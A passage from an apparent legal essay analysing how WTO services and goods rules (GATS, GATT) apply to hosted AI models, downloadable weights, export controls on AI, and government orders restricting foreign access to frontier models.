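The type of supplier probably matters less. In the payments case, the panel found that companies other than banks could supply "banking services", rejecting China's argument that the term meant services provided by banks. By the same reasoning, a software company could supply legal advice, unless the schedule limits the commitment to a particular type of supplier.

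A foreign law firm might instead use a hosted model to draft its advice. Its clients are buying legal services, and the model is an input. Under WTO scheduling guidelines, a commitment on one service gives no right to supply uncommitted services that are inputs to it. China relied on this guideline in the payments case and failed because it had not shown that the card networks' services were inputs. A country that has made commitments on legal services but not data processing could still invoke the guideline against an AI company that sells to law firms.

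Governments have had the same difficulty with cloud computing, the service most similar to hosted AI. A WTO list of services not named in W/120 describes a discussion of whether cloud computing was new or fell under existing headings, such as database or storage services. One view was that it combined data processing, telecommunications and other services.

### Old entries and new technology

A government might argue that it never committed to allowing access to AI, because nobody negotiating in 1993 had language models in mind. China lost when it made a similar argument about online music.

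When China joined the WTO in 2001, it made a commitment on "sound recording distribution services". It later barred foreign-invested companies from distributing music over the internet, and argued that its commitment covered only physical recordings such as CDs. In *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), the WTO's Appellate Body held that the words "sound recording" and "distribution" were generic enough that what they apply to may change over time. WTO members take on their commitments for an indefinite period. If each commitment kept the meaning it had on the day a government made it, two countries with identically worded commitments could have different obligations only because one joined later.

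China also argued that a panel should resolve doubts in favour of the government that made the commitment. The Appellate Body found no doubt to resolve, and added that interpretation aims to find the common intention of the parties, not what China alone had intended.

"Data processing" is at least as generic as "sound recording distribution", so this ruling helps a supplier of hosted AI a good deal. But China's case was about a new way of delivering a familiar service, since a song is much the same whether it arrives on a disc or over the internet. A model that writes software or advises on a divorce may be a new service altogether, and the GATS lets governments open sectors gradually, through negotiation. If every service performed by a computer counted as data processing, a government that opened data processing might also have opened law, medicine and education.

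The UN's preference for the more specific description limits that danger, since a dedicated legal or medical product would go under the heading for legal or medical services. A general-purpose model may have no more specific heading, in which case a panel would have to choose between classifying it as data processing, putting it under a residual heading such as "other" computer services, and finding that no commitment covers it. Data processing seems the most likely result, although no panel appears to have classified an AI service yet.

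### What the main schedules commit

This result would matter in many countries, since Chander counts at least 77 with commitments on data processing, though some of those commitments are narrower than the full heading. An earlier count that Chander cites found 76 countries with commitments on data processing and 60 with commitments under the telecommunications heading for online processing.

The United States and the EU have some of the most open commitments on computer services. Lawyers generally read their 1994 schedules as full commitments for modes 1, 2 and 3, with "none" (meaning no limitations) entered for both market access and national treatment. Mode 4 is unbound except for the categories of staff listed in the horizontal section. On this reading, either would need an exception to exclude a foreign hosted model that counts as a computer service, whether the supplier sold it from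 abroad or through a local subsidiary.

The wording still leaves some room for argument. In the Doha round of trade negotiations, the *US Revised Services Offer* proposed adopting the UN classification for computer services at the two-digit level if other members made meaningful new commitments. This would have tied the US commitment to the whole UN division for computer services, so whether hosted AI was data processing or some other computer service would have mattered less. The round never produced a services agreement, and the offer did not take effect.

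Classification matters more for China. Lawyers usually read its commitment on data processing as "none" (no limitations) for modes 1 and 2, while its mode 3 terms vary among computer services. Its commitment on value-added telecommunications is narrower and requires foreign companies to operate through joint ventures in which they hold at most half the shares. ECIPE, a trade policy institute in Brussels, lists online data processing among the value-added telecommunications services in which China has restricted foreign investment since December 2001. An American AI company would therefore want a panel to treat its model as a computer service. China would have good reason to call it telecommunications, though its domestic classification would not settle what its WTO commitment means.

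Classifying a hosted model by the sector in which it is used can give another answer. China's accession schedule (WTO, 2001) lists "none", meaning no limitations, for market access to legal services through modes 1 and 2, but excludes the practice of Chinese law. If a panel classified an AI adviser as a legal service, a company in Lyon could claim access for a product that advises Shanghai exporters on French contracts, but not for one that advises them on Chinese employment law. For mode 3, the schedule allowed foreign law firms to operate only through representative offices in listed cities.

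### Are downloaded weights goods?

If a hospital in Santiago downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own servers, it has received a copy, and the transaction looks more like buying a product than a service.

The distinction between goods and services matters because Article XI of the GATT prohibits restrictions on exporting "any product" to another member, other than duties, taxes and charges. The prohibition has exceptions, but it applies to goods generally, without requiring a scheduled commitment, and expressly mentions export licences. The GATS has no equivalent general ban on export restrictions.

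The argument for treating model weights as goods starts with weights stored on a physical drive. In *China – Publications*, the Appellate Body applied China's commitments on the right to import goods to China's rules on films for cinemas, although China argued that those rules regulated content and services. By the same reasoning, such a drive would probably be a good. It would then be odd if an exporter could avoid the GATT by sending the same file over the internet. The buyer can store, copy and run the file without further help from the supplier, much as they could use a machine.

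On the other side, nothing tangible crosses the border in a download. Tariff schedules were designed for physical things, and in the same case the Appellate Body treated the sale of music over the internet as a service. Roessler's *Appellate Body Ruling in China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* discusses a question raised by other commentators, whether a paper lottery ticket is automatically a good or merely part of a lottery service. Someone who regards the ticket as incidental could say the same of a drive containing model weights. Both sides can therefore argue that the physical carrier should not matter, yet reach opposite conclusions.

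The disagreement is about whether a "product" in the GATT has to be tangible, which WTO members have not settled. Under existing cases, model weights on a drive are probably goods. The status of downloaded weights is still open, though the cases lean towards treating them as services. Installing, adapting or maintaining the model for a customer is a service either way, and *EC – Bananas III* allows a panel to apply both the GATT and the GATS to a measure that affects both goods and services.

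Whether weights are goods matters for China's draft export controls. If they are, *Japan – Semiconductors* is directly relevant, because the panel also found that delays of up to three months in issuing export licences breached Article XI. It contrasted these delays with automatic licensing, and cited an earlier case in which a licence issued on the fifth working day counted as automatic. China's automatic licences for open-source releases would therefore comply if they were issued promptly, but a discretionary licence to install a restricted model abroad would need an exception, even if China treated all foreign buyers alike.

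If weights are services, a complaining government would have to show a breach of MFN or find a scheduled commitment that applies to exports. If they are goods, the hospital in Santiago would, oddly, have stronger protection against an export ban when it wanted to download a model than when it relied on a hosted one every day.

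## May a government stop its own AI companies from serving foreigners?

The GATS mostly allows a government to order its own AI companies to cut off users abroad, even if that government has fully opened its market for computer services. The main GATS duties protect foreign services and suppliers, while these users are foreign customers. Foreign-owned companies that operate in the country imposing the limit are an exception. A few duties about publishing and administering rules may also apply.

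### Suppliers have rights and customers do not

The treaty on goods, the GATT, limits export restrictions more than the services treaty does. Article XI contains a general ban on them, and the GATT's version of MFN covers products "destined for" other countries as well as products coming from them. If the United States lets a company ship a machine to Canada freely but requires a licence to ship it to Japan, Japan can at least argue that this breaches MFN.

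The GATS has no counterpart to GATT Article XI, and its MFN, market access and national treatment duties all concern "services and service suppliers of any other Member". *The General Agreement on Trade in Services and Related Instruments* (1994) defines a service of another member, in cross-border trade, as one that comes from that member's territory. When an American laboratory in California answers a prompt from Osaka, the service comes from the United States, so for the purposes of Washington's duties it is a domestic service sold by a domestic company. The person in Osaka is a "service consumer", and none of the three duties mentions consumers.

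The WTO's *Guidelines for the Scheduling of Specific Commitments* (2001), which members adopted to help each other write schedules, confirm this reading. They say that GATS duties relate to consumers only insofar as a measure affects other members' services or suppliers. The guidelines also say that they are not a legal interpretation of the treaty, but on this point they agree with its text.

### Adlung's argument, duty by duty

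Adlung's 2014 working paper, later published in the *Journal of International Economic Law*, is the fullest treatment of export restrictions under the GATS. He knew of no comparable study when he wrote it. He examines the three main obligations in turn.

Adlung argues that a government's treatment of exporters can breach MFN only if it discriminates among foreign-owned suppliers of different nationalities, or among their services. MFN does not cover discrimination among destinations or customers as such. The United States could therefore let American companies serve hosted models to Britain but not to Brazil, and could extend the country tiers of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule to hosted models.

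This difference from goods may matter less in practice than in principle. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, found few disputes over security-based export controls, and apparently none in which an MFN claim was decided on the merits.

Market access works the same way. Article XVI forbids quotas and the other listed restrictions on the services and suppliers of other members, so a government that has entered "none" for every mode may still cap or ban its own companies' foreign sales.

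National treatment requires a comparison between foreign and domestic suppliers. A government that forbids its own companies to export does not put foreign suppliers at a disadvantage, and may even help them by removing some competitors. Adlung gives the example of special fees meant to deter foreign students or patients. A government could charge them despite full commitments, provided they did not disadvantage foreign-owned universities or hospitals. By the same reasoning, a government could tax foreigners' subscriptions to domestic AI models.

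Adlung knew of no trade friction over this gap, and governments may have good reasons to want it. A country that relies on private hospitals, for example, may want to limit how much capacity they give to visiting patients.

### The exception for foreign-owned companies

Under two WTO panel rulings, a member that commits to letting foreign companies set up on its territory to supply a service (mode 3, or commercial presence) may also have to let them supply that service to customers abroad.

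The earlier case was *Mexico – Telecoms*, in which the WTO adopted the panel report in 2004. The United States complained, among other things, about Mexico's treatment of "commercial agencies", companies that sell telephone service over lines they lease from others. CUTS's *The Mexico Telecoms Case* (2023) explains that Mexico had failed to ensure US suppliers access to its public networks, which kept them from offering these services within Mexico and from reselling international calls. Mexico authorised only the operators of international gateways to carry calls abroad, which excluded the agencies.

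The panel held that Mexico's mode 3 commitment extended to calls leaving the country, because the definition of mode 3 specifies where the supplier is present but not where the customer has to be. An American-owned company in Mexico could therefore be supplying a service through commercial presence even when the call ended in the United States.

The panel in *China – Electronic Payment Services* agreed with this reasoning eight years later. China required one company, China UnionPay, to handle certain card payments in Chinese currency between the mainland and Hong Kong or Macao, such as a mainland tourist's restaurant bill in Hong Kong. China argued that its WTO commitments did not extend to those territories, which have their own rights and obligations in the WTO.

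The panel rejected this defence. It held that a foreign company with a presence in China could supply a committed service to foreign recipients "wherever located, and of whatever nationality or origin", subject to any limits in China's schedule. By reserving these payments for one company, China had limited the number of suppliers and breached its market access commitment. In a footnote, the panel gave an example that fits hosted AI well. A mode 3 commitment on data processing would allow a foreign company established in one member's territory to process data for a consumer in another's.

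These rulings are fairly good authority, but the Appellate Body never reviewed them. *Telecommunications and the World Trade Organization* (Wellenius, Galarza and Guermazi, 2005) says that neither government appealed in the Mexican case, although both disagreed with parts of the panel's report. The Mexican panel relied partly on a chairman's note from the telecoms negotiations that mentioned international services, and that note would not help in a dispute about AI. But the payments panel reached the same result from the general definition of mode 3.

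A government defending an export ban could cite the scheduling guidelines, where a table describes mode 3 as a service "delivered within the territory of the Member". It could also cite academic criticism by Neven and Mavroidis, who object in *Mexico – Measures Affecting Telecommunications Services* that Mexico exported the service of completing incoming calls and had made no commitment on exporting it. Their objection concerns another part of the Mexico ruling, but it reflects a similar doubt about turning promises on imports into duties on exports.

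Governments could have avoided the problem by reserving in their schedules a right to restrict exports. Adlung looked for such reservations and found none, apparently because nobody had anticipated the need. Since hardly any mode 3 entries are "unbound", the exception could apply in many scheduled sectors.

The restriction must still be one listed in Article XVI. Several items on that list refer to the "total" value or quantity of a service, and a government might argue that a limit on foreign sales alone is not a limit on the total. Adlung doubts this argument would succeed. He relies on the panel in *US – Gambling*, which took "total" to mean that the limit must set a maximum, and infers that a ceiling on sales to one group of customers is enough. The payments ruling also supports him, because China had restricted only one class of transactions.

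A licence requirement is harder to classify than a ban. Under the scheduling guidelines, an approval requirement counts as a market access restriction only if it contains one of the listed limits. If officials refuse every application, the requirement works as a quota of zero. If they approve most applications after a security check, it probably falls outside Article XVI. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was formally a licence requirement, so a panel examining a similar order against a foreign-owned laboratory would need to know how officials handled applications.

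### Two laboratories in California

Suppose two AI laboratories in California sell a bank in Osaka access to their hosted models. American investors own one, and a Japanese company owns 80 per cent of the other. The US government then forbids both to serve anyone abroad. Assume that hosted models count as data processing and that the United States has made a full mode 3 commitment on it, as lawyers generally believe.

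The complaint would have to come from the Japanese government, whose possible claims look like this:

| Whose treatment Japan complains about | MFN | Market access | National treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The American-owned laboratory | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| The Japanese-owned laboratory | Only if the US lets a laboratory owned from a third country, such as Korea, serve customers abroad | Probably a good claim under mode 3 | Only if the US lets American-owned laboratories serve customers abroad |
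| The bank, as a customer | No claim | No claim | No claim |

The American-owned laboratory may lose a lot of money, and the bank may lose a tool it depends on. Neither loss gives Japan a claim, because Japan would have to identify a Japanese service or supplier that the United States had treated badly, and there is none when an American company sells a service from California. The laboratory could ask the United States government, which imposed the ban, for help.

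The Japanese-owned laboratory is a Japanese supplier, so Japan could bring a market access claim on its behalf. The United States could not defend the quota by showing that it treated both laboratories alike, because a quota can breach Article XVI without discriminating. But equal treatment would defeat a national treatment claim.

If Japan won, the United States could comply by letting the Japanese-owned laboratory serve customers abroad while keeping the ban on the American one, because the GATS allows a government to treat foreign suppliers better than its own. The bank would then regain access only to the Japanese-owned laboratory's model. This would be an odd result for a measure meant to keep foreigners from using a dangerous model, and the United States would almost certainly invoke the security exception before accepting it.

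Whether another country has a claim therefore depends largely on who owns or controls the company. Japan would not gain a claim through a Japanese investor who held 30 per cent of a laboratory's shares but could not appoint most of its directors or otherwise direct it. The June order applied to the models of Anthropic, an American company, so the part that cut off people abroad probably breached none of the three main duties, whether or not it had a sound basis in US law.

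The exception could also matter in China. If China's draft controls stopped an American-owned developer in Shanghai from installing its own model for a client in Singapore, the United States could make the same argument, but it would have to find a Chinese mode 3 commitment that covered the service.

### Can Japan argue for the bank?

Japan might point out that the GATS definitions cover exports as well as imports, so a service going from California to Osaka is mode 1 trade. Japan could then argue that if the United States has entered "none" for mode 1, it has promised not to restrict this trade in either direction.

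This argument fails because the treaty's duties are narrower than its scope. The treaty covers a ban on exporting services because the ban affects trade in services. But when the United States wrote "none", it gave up its right to limit other members' services and suppliers, which do not include the American-owned laboratory or its services. The scheduling guidelines likewise describe mode 1 commitments as covering services that arrive from another member's territory.

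Japan would do better to argue that the bank is a service supplier. The bank sells banking services, and the United States has cut off the AI it buys as an input. This argument is consistent with the guidelines, under which a measure aimed at consumers can affect foreign suppliers. The Appellate Body's broad reading of "affecting" in *EC – Bananas III* also helps.

The argument works only if the bank takes part in international trade. If it lends from its offices in Osaka to people who live there, that lending is not trade in services under the GATS. But if the bank also serves companies in California over the internet, the ban may have changed the conditions of competition in favour of its American rivals, which still have the AI tool. Japan could then claim a breach of national treatment if the United States had opened the relevant banking service through mode 1.

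The United States would probably cite a passage in the guidelines under which a government need not extend national treatment to a supplier in another member's territory. Read literally, the passage is too broad, because suppliers under mode 1 are always located abroad and governments regularly make national treatment commitments for mode 1. The stated reason is that the GATS does not require a government to act outside its jurisdiction, but a ban on what a company in California may sell operates inside American jurisdiction.

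But the guidelines apply the same idea to subsidies, which is a better precedent for Washington. A government that subsidises banks at home does not have to subsidise banks abroad. A panel might treat access to domestic AI the same way, as an advantage that a government may keep for companies on its own territory. A market access claim would face another obstacle, because under a footnote to Article XVI, the ban on quotas for operations and output does not cover measures that limit inputs.

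Japan has a better chance under MFN if the United States distinguishes among foreign countries. Suppose banks in Seoul may use an American model but banks in Osaka may not, and both compete for customers in California. Japan could argue that the United States treats a Japanese supplier worse than a like Korean one, and it would not need a commitment in the American schedule to do so. Adlung concludes that MFN does not discipline discrimination among customers "per se", which leaves some room for this claim because the customer here is also a competing supplier.

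This is too narrow to support a general right of access, but it is a real risk for a government that favours businesses from some foreign countries over others. It would not have helped against the June order, which initially covered all foreign persons. Nor would it help a student, or a hospital that treats only local patients.

Japan could also try an unusual kind of complaint under Article XXIII, which lets a member challenge even a lawful measure if it deprives the member of a benefit it could reasonably have expected from another member's commitment. Japan would have to show it expected that an American promise to admit foreign suppliers would also secure American exports. That would be difficult if, as Adlung's search suggests, nobody was thinking about export restrictions when governments wrote their schedules.

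Governments that want a right to buy foreign AI could negotiate one. Article XVIII allows members to add commitments on matters that market access and national treatment do not cover. In telecommunications, more than 100 members have used it to accept rules requiring major telephone companies, whoever owns them, to connect other suppliers on non-discriminatory terms. In *Mexico – Telecoms*, the panel applied those rules to calls arriving from abroad, which in effect obliged a Mexican company to export a service.

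Adlung suggested that interested governments could develop similar commitments for other sectors, but he saw little demand. He also noted that export restrictions may do less harm in services than in goods, because customers can often switch to another supplier, particularly online. That is plausible for a bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot, but much less so if only one or two companies have a model that can do the job and the same government controls access to them.

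### Publication and fair administration

Some GATS duties apply whether or not the supplier is foreign. Article III requires members to publish measures "of general application" that affect the operation of the agreement, and to answer each other's requests for specific information about them. This wording is broad enough to include limits on a country's own companies serving foreigners, so Japan could ask the United States to explain a general rule of this kind even if Japan had no right to have it removed.

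It is less clear whether Article III applies to a confidential letter to one company, like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June. Such a letter can count as a measure, but not every measure is one of general application. Article VI separately provides for review of "administrative decisions", which suggests that the negotiators distinguished general rules from decisions in individual cases. A letter to one company about two models looks like an individual decision.

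On the other hand, the letter affected users all over the world, and their governments had as much reason to read it as they would a regulation. If Article III did not cover a letter to the only company that offers a service, governments could easily evade the duty to publish.

The narrower reading still seems somewhat better for a single letter, because the letter legally bound only one company and left other developers free to serve foreigners. If Commerce sent the same letter to every leading AI company, it would be hard to deny that the department had made a general rule.

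Besides the exception for emergencies, a government may withhold confidential information if disclosing it would harm the public interest or a company's legitimate commercial interests. That could justify withholding the details of a way around a model's safeguards, but would hardly justify hiding the licence requirement itself.

Article III also requires governments to notify the WTO at least once a year of new or changed rules that significantly affect trade in sectors they have committed, but they have not been very diligent about this. According to Adlung, the WTO received only about 500 notifications from 1995 to the end of 2013, nearly half of them from Albania, China and Switzerland. He could not identify any that clearly concerned export restrictions.

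Article VI may be more useful against a confidential letter. It requires members to administer their general measures in a "reasonable, objective and impartial manner" in sectors where they have made commitments. Even if the letter to Anthropic was not a general measure, the export control regulations behind it were, and Commerce was administering them when it sent the letter. A complaining government could point to the 90 minutes that Anthropic reportedly had to comply, the absence of interagency review, and the use of a provision on military-intelligence users to cut off everyone abroad. The United States would reply that it had to act quickly on a serious vulnerability.

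The United States could also argue that Article VI does not apply when its own company is exporting, because its commitments concern foreign suppliers. A complainant could point to the text, which applies the duty to general measures "affecting trade in services" in a committed sector and does not mention the supplier's nationality. A panel could accept either view.

If a supplier needs authorisation for a service on which the government has made a commitment, Article VI also requires officials to decide on a complete application within a reasonable time.

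The duty to provide prompt review of administrative decisions applies even in sectors without commitments. It refers to "an affected service supplier" without requiring the supplier to be foreign, so its wording covers Anthropic as well as the Japanese-owned laboratory, although only another government could enforce it at the WTO. An affected business could at least file a case in an American court, as Legion LegalTech did, but it is unclear whether such review is prompt enough because Commerce lifted the order before any ruling.

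These duties concern procedure, so Commerce could publish its rule, consider applications fairly, allow an appeal, and still refuse to let an American laboratory serve the bank in Osaka.

### China's complaint about chip controls

China has already challenged American export controls at the WTO. It requested consultations on 12 December 2022 in *United States – Measures on Certain Semiconductor and Other Products* (DS615, 2022), two months after the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The controls also restrict what American companies and individuals may do to support chipmaking in China, so they limit exports of services as well as goods.

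Jaffe reports that, for goods, China invoked both MFN and the ban on export restrictions. For services, it relied only on Article VI of the GATS, and did not claim a breach of MFN, market access or national treatment. China argued that the United States had not administered its rules on the activities of American persons reasonably, objectively and impartially, and had not provided proper review.

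China's complaint includes an MFN claim for goods but not for services, which is what one would expect if its lawyers read the GATS as Adlung does. The rules singled out China, so its lawyers had strong reason to include an MFN claim for services if they thought it was a good one. The omission is only modest evidence, since the dispute is mainly about goods and a government can leave out a claim for tactical reasons. But China revised or supplemented its complaint three times between February 2023 and January 2025, and Jaffe's account of the claims still lists only Article VI for services.

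China also complained that the United States had told certain chip companies to apply for licences before it published the new requirements. That resembles the letter to Anthropic, but China brought this claim under the GATT's publication rule, not Article III of the GATS. China's complaint was also stronger than one about the Anthropic letter would be, because the chip requirements soon became a published rule for the whole industry.

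The United States agreed to consultations but maintained that the WTO cannot review national security measures. The case had still not gone to a panel when Jaffe's article appeared in 2026.

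## May a government refuse AI access to foreign people and foreign-owned firms inside its borders?

A government takes a greater legal risk by refusing AI to foreigners inside its borders than by cutting off foreigners abroad. Some of those inside are companies that sell services there, and the GATS protects them as suppliers even when they are the AI company's customers. If such a firm loses an AI tool that its local rivals keep, its home government may have a good national treatment claim. Individual foreigners have much weaker protection.

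### AI as something a business buys

The bank in Osaka had a weak claim against an American export ban because it operated mostly outside the United States. A Japanese-owned consultancy in New York that uses a hosted model to analyse its clients' data has a stronger claim. It sells consulting through commercial presence (mode 3), so it counts as a Japanese supplier in the American market.

The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (1995) covers rules on what a foreign-owned firm may buy, because it counts measures on "the purchase, payment or use of a service" among those that affect trade in services. If the United States denied AI to a Japanese-owned consultancy, Japan would rely on the American commitment for consulting rather than one for AI, which avoids most of the difficulty of classifying a hosted model. A country with a consulting commitment could breach national treatment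 by denying AI to foreign-owned consultancies, even if it has promised nothing on data processing. A footnote excludes limits on inputs from one of the market access rules, but Article XVII, the national treatment rule, has no such footnote.

National treatment requires a government to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones, but it doesn't entitle them to AI access. The GATS does guarantee access to one other input, because its telecommunications annex requires members to let foreign suppliers use public networks, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, to supply a scheduled service. No annex guarantees access to AI, so a government may deny a model to every consultancy in the country, foreign and domestic. The United States might add that negotiators wrote separate rules for inputs when they wanted to protect them. But the annex guarantees access, while Article XVII guarantees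 equal treatment, so the annex is not a good reason to conclude that Article XVII excludes inputs.

Many foreigners inside the country cannot use this argument because they are not supplying services. A Brazilian student in Boston who loses access to a chatbot is only a consumer, and a Japanese-owned factory in Kentucky is not supplying a service when it builds cars. But if the company that provides the student's chatbot were Japanese-owned, Japan might bring a market access claim on its behalf. Adlung points out that the panel rulings on exports through mode 3 also apply to sales to foreigners within the country.

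### A rule based on ownership

Suppose an American-owned consultancy in New York competes with the Japanese-owned one. To win under Article XVII, Japan would have to show that:

- the United States has scheduled consulting for mode 3, without a reservation that permits the rule
- the rule affects the supply of consulting
- the Japanese-owned firm and its services are "like" the American ones
- the rule treats the Japanese-owned firm less favourably

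The American schedule lists management consulting. A rule that decides which consultancies may use the model affects the supply of that service. If the entry is a full commitment for mode 3 (commercial presence), the dispute would mostly be about whether foreign-owned and domestic consultancies are "like" suppliers and whether the rule treats the foreign-owned ones less favourably.

If the government forbade AI companies to serve any firm in which foreigners hold more than half the shares, the Japanese-owned consultancy would lose access to the model while its rival kept it. Trade lawyers call this open, or *de jure*, discrimination because the rule itself uses foreign ownership as its test.

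Japan would not have to compare the two firms in detail to show that they are alike. In *Argentina – Financial Services* (2016), the WTO Appellate Body held that a panel may presume likeness when a measure distinguishes by origin alone. It cited a Chinese rule that barred foreign-invested companies from wholesaling imported reading material but allowed wholly Chinese-owned companies to do so. A foreign and a domestic wholesaler could be identical in everything but origin, and so could a foreign and a domestic consultancy.

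Japan would also have a good argument on less favourable treatment if the model lets the rival do the same work with fewer analysts. The United States could reply that other models are just as good, which is plausible for a general-purpose chatbot but much less so for a frontier model with no close substitute. It could not rely on the ban's security purpose at this stage, because the Appellate Body held that a measure's purpose should be considered under the exceptions.

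If the American rule applied at 25 per cent foreign ownership, a consultancy with a passive 30 per cent Japanese shareholder would also lose access to the model. Japan would have no claim on the firm's behalf, because the firm would not count as Japanese under the GATS.

### A rule like the June 2026 order

The June 2026 order did not count US-incorporated companies as foreign. If both consultancies were incorporated in the US, they could keep the model under a similar rule, but could not let employees on temporary work visas use it.

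Suppose each firm has 100 consultants. Thirty at the Japanese-owned firm came from Tokyo on temporary visas, while only four at its rival hold such visas. The same rule applies to both firms, but the Japanese-owned firm loses the tool for almost a third of its staff. Article XVII also covers this kind of discrimination in effect, known as *de facto* discrimination.

Compliance costs could add to the difference. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guidance on the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warns that checking who logs in may not be enough. A company may also have to find internal tools and automated agents that send requests to a restricted model, and check whether foreign employees, contractors or affiliates can reach the model through them. A consultancy that shares its systems with a parent in Tokyo would have more to separate than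 one that operates only in New York.

Japan's case is still harder than under the ownership rule. It could not presume likeness, because this rule distinguishes between employees, not between Japanese-owned and American-owned firms. Japan would have to show that the firms compete, which should be easy if they bid for the same contracts.

The United States could also cite a footnote to Article XVII, but it would help little. Under it, governments need not compensate for disadvantages that come from a supplier's foreign character, which might include an unfamiliar brand name. The Appellate Body distinguishes these from disadvantages that the contested measure causes. The consultants from Tokyo could use the model until the government stopped them, so the measure caused their disadvantage.

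A better American argument is that domestic firms employ foreigners too. An American-owned software consultancy may have more engineers on visas than any Japanese-owned firm in the city. In disputes over technical standards for goods, the Appellate Body compares imports as a group with like domestic products as a group. A panel would probably want a similar comparison between foreign-owned and American-owned consultancies, so evidence of one badly affected firm would not be enough.

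The result is different if the Japanese company operates through a branch. A branch is part of the company in Tokyo, which is not incorporated in the United States, so a rule like the June order would deny the whole branch access to the model. The GATS protects branches as well as subsidiaries, and Japan's claim would be nearly as strong as under the ownership rule.

When Anthropic switched off both models for everyone in June, foreign-owned firms and their American rivals lost the same access. If it had cut off only foreign nationals, firms with many foreign staff would have been at a disadvantage. An order limited to foreign nationals may therefore be less disruptive but harder to defend under Article XVII.

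### Argentina's lists of countries

A government may prefer to approve firms from some countries and refuse firms from others, rather than exclude all foreigners. The closest precedent is a tax dispute.

In 2013 Argentina set criteria for dividing countries into those that cooperated on tax transparency and those that did not. A country was cooperative if it had signed a suitable agreement with Argentina and actually exchanged tax information, or if it had started negotiating one. Eight measures relied on this distinction:

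| Subject | Treatment of non-cooperative countries |
| --- | --- |
| Interest paid to foreign lenders | 35 per cent tax, compared with 15.05 per cent for lenders in cooperative countries |
| Money entering Argentina | Presumed to be unjustified wealth unless the taxpayer proves where it came from |
| Transactions between unrelated parties | Valued under rules meant for related companies |
| Business expenses | Deductible only in the year of payment |
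| Reinsurance | Extra conditions, such as supervision by a regulator that has agreed to share information |
| Stock market orders | Accepted only from intermediaries under a similar kind of regulator |
| Registering a branch in Buenos Aires | Proof of significant business activity elsewhere |
| Taking investments out of Argentina | Central bank permission to buy foreign currency |

Panama, which Argentina had long classed as non-cooperative, brought a complaint. After the WTO set up a panel, Argentina moved Panama to the cooperative list, although the two countries had no agreement and were not negotiating one.

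The panel found in 2015 that all eight measures breached MFN. It noted that a supplier's treatment depended on where it was based, but doubted that origin was the whole explanation, because Argentina's regulations determined which countries were on the list. It began to examine whether access to tax information affected competition between suppliers, but stopped because the cooperative list included countries that exchanged no information. It concluded that the suppliers were "like" suppliers "by reason of origin".

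The Appellate Body reversed this finding in April 2016. It explained that likeness depends on whether the services and suppliers compete. A panel should consider the service and the supplier together, using evidence such as their characteristics, customers' preferences and how the service is classified. The complaining government can skip this analysis only if the measure distinguishes *exclusively* by origin.

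The Appellate Body expected this presumption to be available less often for services than for goods, because domestic regulation can shape a service, its supplier and what customers want, and because a supplier's origin may be hard to determine. The responding government can also rebut the presumption by showing that the measure has some basis besides origin or that another factor affects competition. If it succeeds, the panel has to make the full comparison.

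The panel in Panama's case had not found that Argentina's distinction rested exclusively on origin. It had also failed to assess Argentina's evidence that access to tax information influenced customers' preferences. The Appellate Body therefore reversed the findings of likeness and the MFN ruling that depended on them, but it did not decide whether the suppliers were "like". Third World Network quotes the Appellate Body's conclusion that it would make no recommendation to Argentina because it had not ruled on whether the measures were lawful.

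Panama had more success in arguing about less favourable treatment. The panel had accepted, under national treatment, that three of the tax measures only offset an advantage that suppliers in non-cooperative countries enjoyed. The Appellate Body rejected this approach. A measure that worsens the conditions of competition for like foreign suppliers treats them less favourably, and the government then has to rely on a reservation in its schedule or an exception.

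### Approved-country lists for AI

Suppose the United States lets foreign-owned consultancies use a frontier model only if their owners come from countries with adequate protections against AI theft. It approves South Korea but not Brazil. Brazil would bring an MFN claim and argue that the list of approved countries distinguishes by origin. The United States would answer that the criterion is security and that any country can qualify.

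Panama argued against this kind of defence that governments always have some reason for treating countries differently, so having a reason does not stop a measure from discriminating by origin. The Appellate Body did not decide whether Panama was right. It held that even if Panama had made out an initial case, the panel would still have had to weigh Argentina's evidence about competition. Brazil therefore could not rely on the presumption of likeness.

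This would probably make Brazil's case slower and more expensive, but not hopeless. The United States would have to show that an owner's home country affects competition between consultancies, not just that it worries officials. A defence contractor might refuse to hire a consultancy whose parent company is in a country with weak security laws, but a restaurant chain that wants advice on its menus probably would not care. Brazil could therefore show that its firms and the Korean ones were "like" suppliers in much of the market.

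*National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS*, an article on the Argentine case, argues that the Appellate Body reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons, and that its approach to likeness invites confusion and more litigation. The criticism has some force for AI, because if Brazil's security laws could make Brazilian consultancies unlike Korean ones, the United States might avoid its MFN obligation without having to justify its list under an exception. The Appellate Body's focus on competition limits that risk, but it also makes it hard for a government drawing up a list to predict the outcome.

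A government would weaken its defence by applying its criteria inconsistently. Argentina treated Panama as cooperative even though Panama met none of the conditions. If the United States approved an ally with poor protections and refused another country with good ones, it would struggle to show that the list was really based on security.

Article VII offers a safer method in some cases by letting a government recognise a particular country's standards, licences or certificates when it authorises service suppliers. The government must give other members an adequate opportunity to show that theirs deserve recognition too, and it may not use recognition to discriminate. The United States could, for example, accept a Korean security certificate for consultancies and consider a Brazilian one on its merits.

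### Why workers have weak claims

An Indian engineer on a temporary visa at the American-owned consultancy might also lose access to the model. India would have trouble bringing a claim, because the GATS covers workers only through mode 4, and its annex on the movement of natural persons excludes measures affecting people who seek access to a country's employment market, as well as measures on citizenship, residence or employment on a permanent basis.

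According to Panizzon and Bisong's *Mode 4 'On the Move'*, negotiators wanted to keep trade in services separate from labour migration. Neither industrialised countries nor trade unions wanted the treaty to open labour markets. Panizzon and Bisong read the annex as covering the employees of foreign firms but not those of local firms.

The wording is slightly looser than that, since it refers to people employed by a service supplier of "a Member" without specifying which one. But the definition of mode 4 requires a supplier from one member to supply a service in the territory of another, which an American company in New York is not doing. The narrower reading is therefore more convincing. It excludes the Indian engineer and the foreign employees of Anthropic whom the June order covered.

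India could argue, perhaps correctly, that the annex's exclusions don't apply because a ban on using an AI model has nothing to do with access to jobs or citizenship. But India would still have to identify an Indian service supplier, and the engineer's employer is American.

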